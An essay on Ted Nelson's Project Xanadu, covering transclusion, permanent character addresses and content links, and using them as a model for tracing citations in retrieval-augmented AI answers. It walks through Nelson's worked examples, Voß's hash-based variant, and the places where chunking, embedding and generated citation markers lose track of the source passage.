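# Ted Nelson's transclusion and permanent addresses as a model for source attribution in AI answers

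## Nelson's idea of quotation and how AI systems cite sources

Transclusion is a way of quoting in which a document stores a reference to a passage in another document, and the computer fetches that passage whenever a reader opens the page. The quotation stays connected to its source because the reader sees the source passage itself, displayed in a second place. Ted Nelson, the American writer and designer who coined the word "hypertext" in 1965, put transclusion at the center of Project Xanadu, a plan for a worldwide library of connected documents that he began in 1960. Chatbots and AI search tools now raise a new version of Nelson's problem of keeping text connected to its source. They fetch documents, write an answer from them and attach citations, so a reader's ability to trace a sentence in the answer to the passage behind it depends on how well the software tracked where the information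 came from.

### Nelson's complaint about paper and the Web

Nelson came to computers from literature and film. Stevens (2023) writes in *Code and Critique*, a historical essay on Xanadu, that Nelson published his own tiny magazine as an undergraduate, including one issue that readers had to rotate, unfold and refold. In the fall of 1960 he started graduate work at Harvard and took a computer course. He saw the computer, which most people then thought of as a mathematical machine, as a way to store text, rearrange it and show how its parts connected. According to Stevens, the first AI researchers wanted to know whether manipulating language could make a computer think, while Nelson wanted to know how a computer's manipulation of language could affect human thinking.

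Ted Nelson told a Stanford audience in 1998 that he had been outraged since childhood by "the imprisonment implicit in paper", a remark he published in *The Unfinished Revolution and Xanadu* (Nelson, 1999). *Xanalogical Structure, Needed Now More than Ever* (Nelson, 1999) gives his fuller argument. On paper, an author who quotes someone has to copy the words and add a footnote, and the reader has to find the book. Nelson regarded footnotes and quotation marks as crude substitutes for a connection that paper could not show. Computers could show it, but he thought programmers had used them to imitate paper instead. His everyday example is email, where a reply repeats part of an earlier message, marked with angle brackets, and the rest of that message is out of view.

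Nelson was even angrier about the Web, which he wrote was exactly what his project had been trying to prevent. Its links run one way, and they break when someone moves or renames the page they point to.

### Transclusion, copies and links

Nelson defines transclusion as "the same thing knowably and visibly" in more than one place. The key word is "knowably". A sentence pasted into another document carries no record of where it came from, and anyone can change the copy without changing the original. The definition allows any number of stored copies. Nelson counts a cache, a duplicate that a computer keeps for faster access, as a form of transclusion if it carries the same permanent identifier as the original, so that a reader or a program can establish that the two are one text.

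A Web hyperlink contains the address of a place but none of its words, so a reader who clicks gets whatever is there at the time. Nelson compares the place to a shop window, which we see "however it may be currently decorated, or boarded up".

Nelson's own design also has links, which he calls content links and which people easily confuse with transclusions. A content link is a recorded connection between two different passages. In his worked example, Adam publishes a text and Barker publishes a comment on a hundred characters in the middle of it. The content link joins Barker's comment to those characters without altering either text, and a reader can follow it from either end. Nelson's rule is that content links connect things that are different and transclusions connect things that are the same. By that rule, a citation in an AI answer is usually some kind of link, because the model's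 sentence differs from the source's, and only a verbatim quotation could be a transclusion.

Both connections depend on a document format in which a text is a list of pointers to stored words whose addresses never change.

### What became of Xanadu

Nobody ever finished Xanadu, Nelson's project. The programmer Cal Daniels had a first demonstration running in 1972, on a computer Nelson had rented. The software company Autodesk paid for development in the late 1980s but gave the project up in 1992, after a new group of programmers had decided to rewrite the existing software in another language and the team could no longer meet its deadline. In 1995, Gary Wolf's article "The Curse of Xanadu" in *Wired* called the project the industry's longest-running case of vaporware, software that its makers announce but never deliver. Nelson replied angrily to the article. Crawford (2022), who admires it,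 summarizes the charge as three decades of development without a launch.

The label is a little unfair. By Nelson's count, at least ten of the project's designs reached some stage of demonstration or delivery, and in August 1999 the project released two of them, Udanax Green and Udanax Gold, as open source. That year Ka-Ping Yee wrote a viewer for Green that could show an early and a final draft of the Declaration of Independence side by side, with the shared passages marked. Gold seems to have been much less useful. *Project Xanadu*, a retrospective by the essayist Gwern, quotes the programmer Don Hopkins, who called the release machine-generated code, "unreadable and practically useless". That description fits Gold, which the team wrote largely in Smalltalk, but not Green, which Roger Gregory and Mark Miller wrote in C. In 2014 the project put a small version called OpenXanadu on the Web.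 Even so, *Infrastructure-Agnostic Hypertext* (Voß, 2019) described Nelson's original vision as still unrealized.

Accounts differ on why Xanadu didn't catch on. In *Internet analyses*, a post to an internet history mailing list, Gilmore (2026) blames secrecy, because Xanadu was proprietary and the books about it left out how to build it. Nelson more or less concedes this, writing that the permanent address was the project's central trade secret until 1999. In *Xanadu Was Waiting for Agents*, Sobo (2026) thinks that Nelson specified the system decades before anyone had cheap enough storage or a workable way to name content.

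Gwern's explanation is harsher, and more awkward for anyone who hopes to revive the idea. At a party in December 2024 he saw old machines running Xanadu, showing the Book of Genesis with lines connecting it to commentary, and found it "completely unreadable". He concluded that transcluding exact ranges of text side by side was "a solution in search of a problem", because hardly any text needs line-by-line comparison with another. He is probably right about most web pages, but his argument is less convincing for AI answers, which consist largely of claims from elsewhere that readers may have good reason to check line by line.

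### How an AI system answers from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents for a question and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its input. *ALiiCE* (2024), a paper on grading citations, credits the method to a 2020 publication by Lewis and colleagues. For example, someone might ask a RAG assistant when Project Xanadu released its source code.

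A search program compares the question with a store of documents that other software has already cut into chunks, often a few sentences or paragraphs long, and returns the chunks that match best. For example, it might return one chunk from Nelson's 1999 article, containing the words "until the open source release of prior Xanadu code in August 1999", and another from an encyclopedia entry that dates the release to 1998. Accounts of the release do differ on the year. The program pastes both chunks into the model's input, numbers them, and adds the question and an instruction to cite the chunks by number. The model then writes that Project Xanadu released its earlier code as open source in August 1999, and puts a small 1 after the sentence. The interface turns the 1 into a hyperlink to the article.

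This procedure does not copy Nelson's text into the answer. The model composed a new sentence. If it had put quotation marks around his words, it would still have generated them the same way as the rest of the answer, so they would have matched the source only if the model reproduced them accurately.

OpenSciLM, a system for scientific questions, retrieves open-access papers and generates an answer that cites them, according to *Attribution Gradients* (2025). *ALiiCE* distinguishes models that write citations along with the answer from systems that add them afterwards in a separate step. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), most systems attach sources at the level of a document, a paragraph or a sentence, which is too coarse to catch answers that wrongly merge what several sources reported.

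In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 14,000 conversations with search-enabled chatbots from the spring of 2025. Google's Gemini produced 34% of its answers without explicitly fetching any page, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 24%. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. Perplexity's Sonar visited around ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. These models are now old, and GPT-4o's logs showed only some of the pages it had visited, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between what a system reads and what it credits.

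### Earlier calls for transclusion in AI tools

That gap bothered the computer scientist Ken Perlin. In *Proper attribution in chatbots*, a short blog post, he points out that the sources under a chatbot's answer are only the ones the program selected. He would like to hold the mouse over any part of an answer and see whose writing it came from. Perlin does not mention Nelson, but the only reader who commented on the post said the description reminded them of the interface sketches for Xanadu, and wondered what Nelson thinks of all this.

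The History of the Web's *Nobody bothers with transclusion anymore*, a note of a few sentences, criticizes the new AI tools for lacking any concept of transclusion, under which the sources of data would be "traveling along the same pipes as that data itself". It also acknowledges that Nelson never solved the technical side. AI Focus' *A link is all you need* gives a textbook definition of transclusion alongside the observation that language models connect ideas across many documents and merge them.

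Transclusion cannot provide everything Perlin wishes for. A chatbot also draws on its training text, which it retains as numerical weights, and the weights contain no stored passage for a pointer to point to. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, write that attribution to training data still has more questions than answers, including which parts of an output need it. A document that a system fetches is easier to attribute because the passage is stored and software can point to it.

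Sobo, who works at Zed, a company that makes a code editor, has taken the comparison furthest. He reduces Nelson's design to two rules: refer to a text instead of copying it, and add new versions without overwriting old ones. He argues that the flat Web was good enough for people because they did not really need to follow every link or compare every version, but that AI agents will do both and can cite exact spans for humans to audit. His post advertises Zed's product Delta, which applies the idea to code and the conversations around it. The post is therefore evidence that such references can be built for code, but it offers little evidence about answers drawn from the open Web.

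Hypertext researchers are more cautious. In *The Shadow of the Machine*, a 2025 workshop paper, Millard observes that generative AI often erases the boundaries between the documents it draws on, and he credits hypertext with a tradition of letting readers trace where material came from. He doubts that readers will reliably do so when they already have a quick answer.

Nelson appears to have published nothing on language models. The June 2026 version of Müller-Prove's *Ted Nelson Media Center*, a long catalog of his writings and talks, lists no title on the subject, though an interview could touch on it. The nearest item there is a passage from his 1997 book *The Future of Information*, in which he mocks a future where people put questions to a computer in English while talking bunny rabbits on the screen make them comfortable with "our delirious ignorance". When Nelson spoke in Tokyo in November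 2024, the organizers at Keio University (2024) advertised the internet, the Web and AI as his world come true. Kudo's one-page report on the symposium, in Japanese, describes him telling the story of Xanadu and records no remark about language models. The claim that AI fulfills his vision therefore comes from his hosts. Blockworks' *Project Xanadu* quotes Nelson as saying in 2021 that the original dream remained possible, "But not with today's systems."

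### Five questions about a quoted passage

Suppose the assistant in the invented case quotes Nelson's clause about August 1999 and links to his article. Whether the reader should trust this answer depends on five separate questions, and the answer can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Are the words exact? The model might write "prior Xanadu source code" where Nelson wrote "prior Xanadu code". A program can catch this by comparing characters.
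2. Does the address still lead to them? The link goes to a copy of the article on a server at Brown University. If the university moves the page or someone edits it, an accurate quotation loses its source.
3. Do the words support the claim? The assistant could quote the clause perfectly and attach it to the statement that the 1999 release gave programmers a system they could build on. The clause establishes a date and a kind of license. On the quality of the code it is silent, and Hopkins's verdict on part of it was scathing.
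4. Did the passage influence the answer? The model may have met the date many times in training, in which case it would have written the same sentence without the article.
5. Can the reader see the words in context? Nelson's clause closes a sentence about trade secrets, which explains why the release mattered to him. A reader who sees only the clause misses that.

Nelson designed Xanadu to provide exact quotations, lasting addresses and access to the original context. He left readers largely to judge whether a source supported a claim, though they would at least have the original to hand. The design does not track which sources influenced an answer, because a pointer records where words are stored, and an answer can draw its content from a passage it never quotes.

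## How Nelson's system keeps a quotation tied to its source

A pointer keeps a quotation connected to its source only if the words it points to stay in the same place. Ordinary software doesn't guarantee this. A word processor, for example, reads a file into memory, changes the text and writes the result over the old file. Nelson's 1999 paper explains the alternative step by step, using a simplified form of xu88, the design behind the program that the project released as Udanax Green. In xu88 every character has a permanent address, and any document that uses the character points to that address.

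### Documents made of pointers

The text itself sits in a store where new characters go on the end and nobody can edit or remove existing ones. Project Xanadu's *The Xanadu Model* (1999), a short illustrated summary of the design, calls this store a permascroll. Under that summary's rules, text receives addresses as soon as it reaches the author's main computer, so even drafts have them. In the 1999 paper's worked example, text receives addresses when it is published.

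A document is a content list, an ordered list of pointers to spans, which are runs of consecutive characters in the store. Each pointer is a pair of numbers giving the span's starting address and length. For instance, (101, 100) stands for the hundred characters at addresses 101 to 200. To display a document, the software fetches the characters for each pair in order and joins them into what looks like an ordinary block of text.

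Nelson points out that film editors arrived at the same method independently. They draw up an edit decision list of the stretches of footage to use, in order, and leave the negative in the vault until the end.

Editing changes the list but never the stored text. To delete a passage, the software shortens a span, or splits it in two and drops the middle. To move a passage, it reorders the pairs. To insert new words, it adds them to the store, splits the span at the insertion point and puts a new pair in the gap.

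In *Literary Machines*, Nelson (1981) gives the example of his great-grandfather, Edmund Gale Jewett, who believed that "sea" in Hamlet's "sea of troubles" should be "siege". If *Hamlet* were already in the system, Jewett could publish his own edition as a content list of three entries: everything before "sea", his new word, and everything after it. His readers would get everything except the new word from the addresses of Shakespeare's text, and they could ask to see the original beside his edition.

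### Adam, Barker and link 2053

The 1999 paper gives an example with small invented addresses. Adam publishes the first text in the system, whose 300 characters take addresses 1 to 300. Barker then publishes 217 characters, which take addresses 301 to 517. The part of Barker's text at addresses 351 to 400 is a comment on Adam's characters 101 to 200.

Barker's readers can see his comment but can't yet go directly to the passage it discusses, so he makes a content link, which gets its own address, 2053. The link has three parts: a list of spans on one side, here (351, 50); a list of spans on the other, here (101, 100); and a type, "comment". Barker includes the link in his document by adding its address to his content list, as if it were one more character. Adam doesn't have to agree to any of this, and thousands of other people could attach links to the same hundred characters without knowing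 about one another.

Adam now revises. For version 2 he inserts 67 characters, which take addresses 7784 to 7850 because other people have been publishing in the meantime. To make the arithmetic definite, suppose that he inserts them after character 166. For version 3 he deletes characters 101 to 166. The content lists look like this:

| Document | Content list | Characters of text |
|---|---|---|
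| Adam, version 1 | (1, 300) | 300 |
| Barker, version 1 | (301, 217), then link 2053 | 217 |
| Adam, version 2 | (1, 166), (7784, 67), (167, 134) | 367 |
| Adam, version 3 | (1, 100), (7784, 67), (167, 134) | 301 |

Link 2053 is unchanged and still points to addresses 101 to 200. Version 2 contains all 100 of those characters, but Adam's insertion splits them into two groups, and the software can show the link attached to both. Version 3 contains only characters 167 to 200, and the link stays attached to those 34.

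A link that recorded positions in the document would have pointed mostly to the wrong text. Positions 101 to 200 of version 3 contain the 67 new characters, which Barker had not seen when he wrote his comment, and only 33 of the characters he was writing about. Project Xanadu once used such links. According to *Xanalogical Media*, Nelson's draft of the 1999 paper, the 1972 design defined connections between positions in pairs of documents, and each document had to keep a record of them, which became unworkable as the number of connected documents grew. Around 1980 Roger Gregory and Mark Miller replaced it with a design that gives addresses to the contents of documents instead of positions in them.

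Programmers outside the project still found the distinction easy to miss. Durand's mailing-list post *more Green information* (2000) reproduces his emails with Gregory about how the released code worked. Durand suggested that links should be stored by document position. Gregory replied "Ha" and typed a sentence with a few x's added at the front, which shifted the links off the words they marked and into the middle of other words.

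### Finding shared text by address

The software compares addresses to find both quotations and the places where links attach. A span (a, m) starts at address a and contains m characters. Any characters it shares with another span (b, n) run from the larger of a and b to the smaller of a + m − 1 and b + n − 1. If the first address is greater than the second, the spans share nothing.

For link 2053 and Adam's version 3, the software compares (101, 100) with each pair in the list. The overlap with (1, 100) would have to run from 101 to 100, so there is none. The span that starts at 7784 is far out of range. The overlap with (167, 134) runs from 167 to 200. The same procedure shows that versions 1 and 3 share 234 characters, at addresses 1 to 100 and 167 to 300. No one had to mark those characters as shared. According to *Xanalogical Media*, the system does not store transclusions as separate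 objects but recognizes them as identical ranges of addresses.

Nelson's example compares only Adam's own versions, but a quotation by someone else works identically. Suppose a third author, Clark, writes an essay that quotes characters 101 to 166 of Adam's first version, with 80 characters of new text before the quotation and 40 after it. If the new text takes addresses 9001 to 9120, Clark's content list is (9001, 80), (101, 66), (9081, 40). Clark's document contains no copy of Adam's words, and three things follow from the list:

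- A program that compares Clark's list with Adam's version 1 finds the 66 shared characters and can mark them in both.
- A reader who selects the quotation can open its original context. The software finds the position of addresses 101 to 166 in Adam's version 1, opens that version at that point and displays the two documents side by side.
- Barker's comment turns up as well. Its link points to 101 to 200, which overlaps Clark's quotation, so a reader of Clark's essay can discover that Barker disputed the passage.

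The last of these is the most unusual. A footnote leads from a quotation to its source, but not to what other people have written about the source.

In the early 1980s, Project Xanadu had commands for finding passages that documents share. *The Operation of the Xanadu Hypertext System* (1982), which describes the software at that time, lists a command that takes two sets of passages and returns every pair of parts with the same original source. Another command returns the identifier of every document that contains a given passage.

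A quotation of a quotation also leads back to the first author. *The Xanadu Model* requires the software to convert every reference into permanent addresses, partly to avoid circular references between documents. If a fourth author quotes Adam's words from Clark's essay, the new content list contains (101, 66), which are Adam's addresses. Adam gets the credit, but a reader cannot tell from the addresses whether the fourth author read Adam or only Clark. A journalist or historian would often want to know both the original source and where the fourth author found it.

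Nelson's system identifies text by its addresses, regardless of spelling. If Clark had retyped Adam's 66 characters, the copy would have received new addresses, and a comparison would find no connection. Two people who independently write the same sentence also produce two different texts. A language model that writes out a sentence from a retrieved document is likewise retyping it, so even an exact copy would have no connection to its source.

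### Tumblers and enfilades

The addresses in Nelson's example are plain whole numbers. Gregory and Miller designed the real ones, which are sequences of numbers called tumblers that show where a text comes from. The 1982 description gives 1.0.2.0.3.0.2.15 as the address of a link. The zeros separate the fields, which identify server 1, user account 2 on that server, document 3 in that account, and item 2.15 in that document. In the last field, the 2 marks the region of the document that holds links rather than text, and the 15 marks the fifteenth link there. The address of the first character of the document's text would end in 1.1.

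Extra numbers inside a field show descent. A version made from document 23.0.17.0.256 might have the address 23.0.17.0.256.2, and a version made from that one would be 23.0.17.0.256.2.1. The scheme can always make room for another server, document or version by adding a number, so existing addresses never change.

A tumbler is useful for attribution because its first fields identify a server and an account. Gregory told Durand that the project used tumblers partly to encode location and authorship. A web address encodes something similar for a page, but in Xanadu this information comes with each character, wherever anyone quotes it.

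The design gives each character a permanent address as well as a position in the document, which changes whenever somebody edits the text before it. A content list translates between the two, and Gregory called that translation fundamental to the whole design.

The translation is easy for one short document, but finding every document in a worldwide library that contains a given sentence is much harder. Enfilades were meant to solve this problem. An enfilade is a tree-shaped index in which each branch records how much text lies below it and how far that text is from the start of the branch above. When an author inserts a paragraph near the beginning of a long book, everything after it moves, but the software only has to adjust the numbers along a few branches. Udanax Green used one enfilade to store the text, one for each document to hold its content list, and another to search backwards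 from a span of text to all the documents that include it.

Enfilades were among the project's trade secrets, but they only made the system faster. Nelson describes them as methods "for efficiency", and a slow program that compared every list with every other would return the same answers. Speed would still have mattered a great deal in a worldwide library. Durand worried that a heavily edited document would break up into very many small spans, each of which the software would have to look up. Gregory conceded the point but thought it minor, since readers fetch only a few screens of text at a time. He also acknowledged that the released code did not store enough information to remove a document or edit a link, and that in the worst case, the time for some searches grew with the square root of the amount of material.

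### Why the quotation does not update itself

A quotation in xu88 keeps showing the text that was quoted, even after the source document changes. When Adam drops characters 101 to 166 from version 3, they disappear from his new list but remain in the store, and Clark's list still points to them, so Clark's readers see what Clark quoted. If Adam had corrected a wrong date in the passage, the new date would have received new addresses and appeared in Adam's new version, but Clark's essay would still show the old one. Reference works commonly explain transclusion differently, as a way to store a passage once and have every document that includes it pick up later corrections, as happens with wiki templates.

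Nelson is partly responsible for the confusion about whether a quotation changes with its source. In *Literary Machines* (1981), he described a quotation as a window through which readers of one document see part of another, and he wrote that documents quoting a passage "may be automatically 'updated'" when its owner changes it. He added that an author could instead fix a window at a moment in time, and then readers would see later revisions only if they asked, "What has this passage become?" Only the fixed window fits the design in the 1999 paper, where every content list points to frozen text.

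In the 1981 book, Nelson also explains how the system would keep authors from removing text that others had quoted. He wanted publishing to be a solemn act, probably with a signed form, after which an author could withdraw a document only through a lengthy formal process. The author could publish a replacement, and the system could send new readers to it, but the old version had to stay because other people's links depended on it. Authors who disliked these terms could keep a document formally private but let everyone read it, which Nelson called "privashing". They could then change or delete it at will, but they would earn no royalties.

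To check whether an answer represents its source fairly, a reader needs the source text frozen as it stood when a person or program quoted it. If the quotation silently changed with its source, it could contradict the sentence written around it.

The drawback is that a frozen quotation also preserves the source's mistakes. If Adam's latest version no longer contained the quoted words, Clark's readers could learn this by comparing addresses, but the comparison would not show whether Adam had withdrawn the claim or had only wanted a shorter document.

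### What the addresses cannot carry

Nelson's software assumes that a comment on some characters still applies to whichever of them survive in a later version. He wrote that this method handles only the "presumptive" inheritance of meaning from one version to the next, and that readers would have to work out the rest using their intelligence and access to the other versions.

That assumption can easily fail. Suppose Barker's comment disputes a date that appears somewhere in characters 101 to 166. Version 3 no longer contains those characters, so the link attaches Barker's objection to 34 characters that do not mention a date. A reader who opens version 1 will understand what happened, but others may conclude that Barker was confused. An insertion can do more damage. If Adam puts "Nobody now believes that" in front of a sentence that Clark quotes, every quoted character keeps its address.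 A comparison of Clark's essay with Adam's new version will show that the quotation matches perfectly, although Adam now rejects what Clark quotes him as asserting.

The design also covers only text registered in its address space. A newspaper article on an ordinary web server has no permanent addresses for its characters, so anyone quoting it inside Xanadu would have to copy the words in, and the copy would receive addresses under the copier's account. In 1981 Nelson suggested a way around this for companies that refused to join. Readers would store their notes and links in Xanadu, and their software would fetch the company's document separately and display the two together. If the company changed the document, the notes would be attached to whatever text had replaced the original, a weakness that links on the Web share.

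Even among willing participants, somebody has to gather all the content lists before anyone can search them for shared passages. Nelson called this "a serious combinatorial challenge" and suggested in 1999 that search engines or the Internet Archive might take it on. Storage also costs money. Under the 1981 plan, whoever published a document paid a minimum rent for disk space, and Nelson expected everything in the system to be paid for. Although a permanent address is never reassigned to another text, there is no guarantee that any computer still holds the original.

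### A version without a single address space

Voß's 2019 model keeps Nelson's pointers but does not require everyone to join one system. It has four kinds of object. A document is any finite sequence of bytes, so an image or a data table counts as well as prose. An identifier permanently refers to exactly one document. A content locator picks out part of a document. An edit list, Voß's counterpart to the content list, describes how to build a new document from parts of others.

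Four functions connect these objects. Let D be the set of documents, I the identifiers, E the edit lists, and S the segments, where a segment is a pair made up of a locator and the document it applies to. Then:

- R: I → D retrieves the document that an identifier refers to.
- T: S → D takes a segment and returns the piece of text or data that it selects.
- A: E → D assembles a new document from an edit list.
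- U: E → P(S) returns the set of segments that an edit list uses. P(S) means all possible sets of segments.

The last function does the work of attribution. Given only the edit list, a program can recover every source that went into the document.

Voß's example builds the greeting "Hello, Alice!" from two documents, "My name is Alice" and "Hello, !". The edit list contains the document to start from, the place to insert something, the document to take it from and the segment to take. Applying U to the list returns two segments, the insertion point in "Hello, !" and the name in "My name is Alice". The first shows that the new greeting is a revision of the old one, and the second is a quotation.

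The locator for the name "Alice" is "char=11,15", in a standard notation for plain text that counts the gaps between characters. Read strictly, it selects only "Alic", so the second number should be 16. The error doesn't affect the model, but it shows how much a character range depends on whoever writes it and whoever reads it counting the same way. Voß stresses that locators in general depend on format. A program can treat the same drawing as a picture, structured markup or a string of characters, and each of these needs its own way of pointing to a part.

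In the example, every identifier is a SHA-1 hash, a code of 40 digits and letters that a program computes from the bytes of a document. Anyone can compute it without a central registry. Changing even one character of the document produces a different hash, so an identifier cannot come to refer to an edited text. In 2017, however, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a new system would need a stronger function. Voß's edit lists fix the text of a quotation as firmly as Nelson's do, without a shared store.

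A tumbler identifies the server and account where a text first appeared, but a hash doesn't show who wrote the text or where to find a copy. Two people who type the same sentence get the same hash, whereas in Xanadu they would get different addresses. Matching hashes are therefore good evidence that two texts are identical, but they don't show which came first. Voß suggests that a system could add a record proving that a particular document existed on a particular server at a particular time. Even an extra space changes the hash, so a working system would also have to convert documents to a standard form before computing it.

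Voß lists other obstacles, and the hardest may be that few programs produce edit lists. Word processors can track changes, but they do not save them in a form that other software can use to trace a passage to its source. Even Project Xanadu fell short of its own design, since the edit lists in OpenXanadu, by Voß's account, identify their sources by ordinary web addresses.

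## Where a retrieval system loses track of the source

A RAG system produces an answer, usually with a few citations, but like the word processors that Voß complained about, it produces no edit list of the pieces that went into the text. It starts with a definite source for every retrieved word, because a program has just fetched the page from a known address. The record of that source loses detail at several points and ends when the model begins to write. The Brown University server's copy of Nelson's 1999 article can serve as the example page, and its clause about the code release in August 1999 as the example text.

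### Fetching and flattening the page

A search program requests the article from the university's server or takes a stored copy from a cache. It then has the address, the time and the exact contents of the page, which is as good a record as the Web allows, but not all of this reaches the reader. OpenAI's web search tool fetches live pages unless a developer limits it to cached ones, and its log can include the searches, the pages the model opened and the text it looked for within a page. But its citations have no field for the date of the copy, and someone who follows one sees the page as it is now.

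Software then converts the page from HTML to plain text. HTML is a tree of nested parts in which a section might contain a heading and three paragraphs, and a table contains rows that contain cells. Most RAG pipelines discard this structure before they do anything else, according to *SPIRE* (Rainey, Acar and Sezer, 2026), a paper on finding evidence in web pages. The words remain, but a reader may no longer be able to tell what they refer to. A cell that contains "1999" could give a date or a price once it has lost its row and column labels.

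Converting an HTML page to plain text also changes character positions. The thousandth character of the text is usually not the thousandth character of the HTML file, so unless the software stores a map between the two, later steps cannot identify an exact place in the original page.

### Chunks and search results

The next program splits the plain text into chunks. OpenAI's documentation for its older Assistants tools gives a default size of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighboring chunks. The overlap keeps sentences that cross a boundary intact, but it also stores nearly every sentence twice. Nelson would have accepted the duplicates if they shared a permanent identifier, but chunks normally get separate ones. Unless the software also records where each chunk begins, it cannot directly identify the end of one chunk and the start of the next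 as the same text.

Chunk boundaries move when a developer changes the settings. Google's *File Search* splits files automatically but also lets developers set the chunk size, and its sample code uses a maximum of 200 tokens with an overlap of 20. Chunk 7 of Nelson's article under one setting contains different words from chunk 7 under another, so a chunk number makes a poor permanent address. A boundary can also fall in the middle of a sentence and separate one of Nelson's clauses from the words that explain it.

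To make the chunks searchable, an embedding model turns each one into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's older defaults used 256 numbers per chunk. The text can't be quoted from those numbers, so the index has to store the text and its origin next to them. If it does, this step loses neither. But an embedding search finds text that resembles the question, while Xanadu's enfilade finds the documents that include the very same characters. An embedding search may return Nelson's article, a blog post that paraphrases it and a page that plagiarizes it, with no sign of which came first.

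When a question arrives, the software ranks the chunks and passes on the best ones, up to 20 under those older defaults, or as many as 16,000 tokens. The results still have clear origins at this stage. OpenAI's current format for file search results has fields for the file name, the retrieved text and a relevance score between 0 and 1, so a program could show the reader the exact passage it found.

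### What the model receives and what it writes

The software now labels the chunks and pastes them into the model's input. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers building their own citation systems, gives each source an ID such as turn0file0, followed by its title, address and date, and sometimes a number for each line. Developers can let the model cite whole documents, blocks or line ranges. The guide recommends blocks for most systems, since line ranges are more precise but harder for the model to get right.

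These IDs are temporary. The first number counts calls to a search tool and the second counts the results within one call, so turn0file0 is the first file from the first search. If a later search returned Nelson's article again, the article would get a different ID, and neither ID refers to anything outside the conversation. A tumbler, by contrast, identifies the same characters in every document that uses them.

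Then the model writes. Let q be the question, d₁ to dₖ the chunks, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ the tokens of the answer so far. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next,

P(yₜ | q, d₁, …, dₖ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

and the software picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation. All the chunks affect each choice at once, together with whatever the model retained from training.

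A computer stores both Clark's essay in the earlier example and an AI answer as lists of numbers. Clark's list is (9001, 80), (101, 66), (9081, 40), and each pair gives the address of some published text. The numbers in the AI answer identify entries in the model's vocabulary, so the token for "August" has the same number whether the model took the month from Nelson's article, the encyclopedia entry or its training. When the assistant writes that the release happened in August 1999, although the encyclopedia chunk dates it to 1998, nothing in the generated words shows where the year came from. Researchers can test whether a passage mattered, for example by removing it and generating the answer again, but that experiment requires a new run of the model.

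Hypertext and RAG also differ in who chooses the sources. In Nelson's system, an author decides to quote a passage, and that choice is part of the document. In a RAG system, a program picks the passages after someone asks a question, and the answer is usually a private text with no public address. Adam could look up every document that included his words, such as Clark's. The owner of a web page has no comparable way to find the AI answers that drew on it.

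Citation is the last step. Under OpenAI's guide, the model writes each citation itself by generating a few special characters, the source's ID and perhaps a range of lines after a sentence. Ordinary software then turns these markers into links. The guide's sample code checks whether an ID has the right form but not whether the source exists, and the guide suggests instructing the model never to invent an ID. A later program can catch an invented ID by looking it up, but this won't catch a real ID attached to the wrong sentence. The model can make either mistake because it generates the markers as text, just as it generates the sentences they follow.

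The weakness matters more for some uses of a citation than for others. In *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, Silvello (2026) distinguishes verification, credit and provenance (where the information came from). A generated marker can serve verification, because a reader can open the source and check the claim. Silvello argues that provenance requires the system to have kept the link from the generated words to the item it retrieved. If a model adds a plausible source to a claim it learned in training, a reader can use the citation to check the claim but not to trace where the model got it.

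### What a citation points to

The most widely used citation formats identify the cited part of an answer far more precisely than the part of the source that supports it. Google's documentation for the Gemini API, which lets other programs use Google's models, gives an example in which Gemini is asked who won Euro 2024, the European soccer championship, and answers in two sentences. The first citation covers characters 0 to 56 of the answer and gives the title and address of an Al Jazeera page. The second covers the next sentence and gives a page from UEFA, which runs the tournament. Neither citation shows where on the page the information is.

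The sample code prints the words between the two positions under the label "Cited text". These words are Gemini's, but a reader could easily mistake them for a quotation from Al Jazeera. The second citation in the example also ends two characters too early, so the code would cut the last word, "title", to "titl".

Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, the reference page for its business platform, describes a similar format. Each web source has an address, a title and a domain. The format gives positions in the answer as byte counts, which need not match character counts. In an example from Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search*, one sentence of a Chicago weather forecast has 121 characters but takes up 129 bytes because each of its eight degree signs needs two. The source for that sentence is a Google results page for Chicago weather, whose contents will be different by the next weekend.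 The forecast's opening claim, that it will be partly cloudy, has no source. The 2025 example also gives each citation a confidence score, 0.87 for the temperatures, but models from Gemini 2.5 onward leave the list of scores empty.

OpenAI's web citations likewise consist of an address, a title, and start and end positions in the answer. Developers can also request the full list of pages the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. File citations are vaguer. They contain the file's ID, its name, and a single number that marks where the citation belongs in the answer. In *How do you find the used bit of text with file search?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, someone who had uploaded a Word document guessed that the number might be a position in the file, and could not recover the passage. The sample output in OpenAI's file search guide cites the same PDF several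 times at position 1176. These citations may refer to different chunks of the PDF, but they have no field that would distinguish them.

| Format | Position in the answer | Identity of the source | Passage in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, web search | Start and end | Address, title | Missing |
| Google Cloud, developer's own documents | Start and end, in bytes | Address, title, document name | Retrieved text |
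| OpenAI, web search | Start and end | Address, title | Missing |
| OpenAI, file search | One point | File ID and name | Missing; text only in separate search results |
| Aleph Alpha, file search | Start and end of the marker | Address, title, file ID | Text, chunk ID, page number, section path |

The last row comes from *File Search*, documentation from the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Its format adds the cited text and its place in the file to the usual web citation. Leaving these details out of the other formats is therefore a design choice, and the search step often has them already. Cohere's *RAG Citations* shows another way to make the source easier to locate. Its citations refer to document IDs that the developer supplies, and each document in its example is a single sentence, so the ID identifies the cited sentence. According to Anthropic, Claude's citations feature records character,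 page or block positions in the source.

Barker's link 2053 joined characters 351 to 400 of his text to characters 101 to 200 of Adam's. The format that Google and OpenAI use for web pages would give the position of Barker's comment but only the address of Adam's whole document, so readers would have to work out which hundred characters Barker meant.

### Quotation, paraphrase and Nelson's two connections

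In Nelson's terms, a verbatim quotation in an AI answer corresponds to a transclusion only if the system has a record of where the quotation came from. A model that writes out a clause of Nelson's word for word has only produced a copy. The copy starts to work like a transclusion once software matches its characters to a stored passage and attaches that passage's address.

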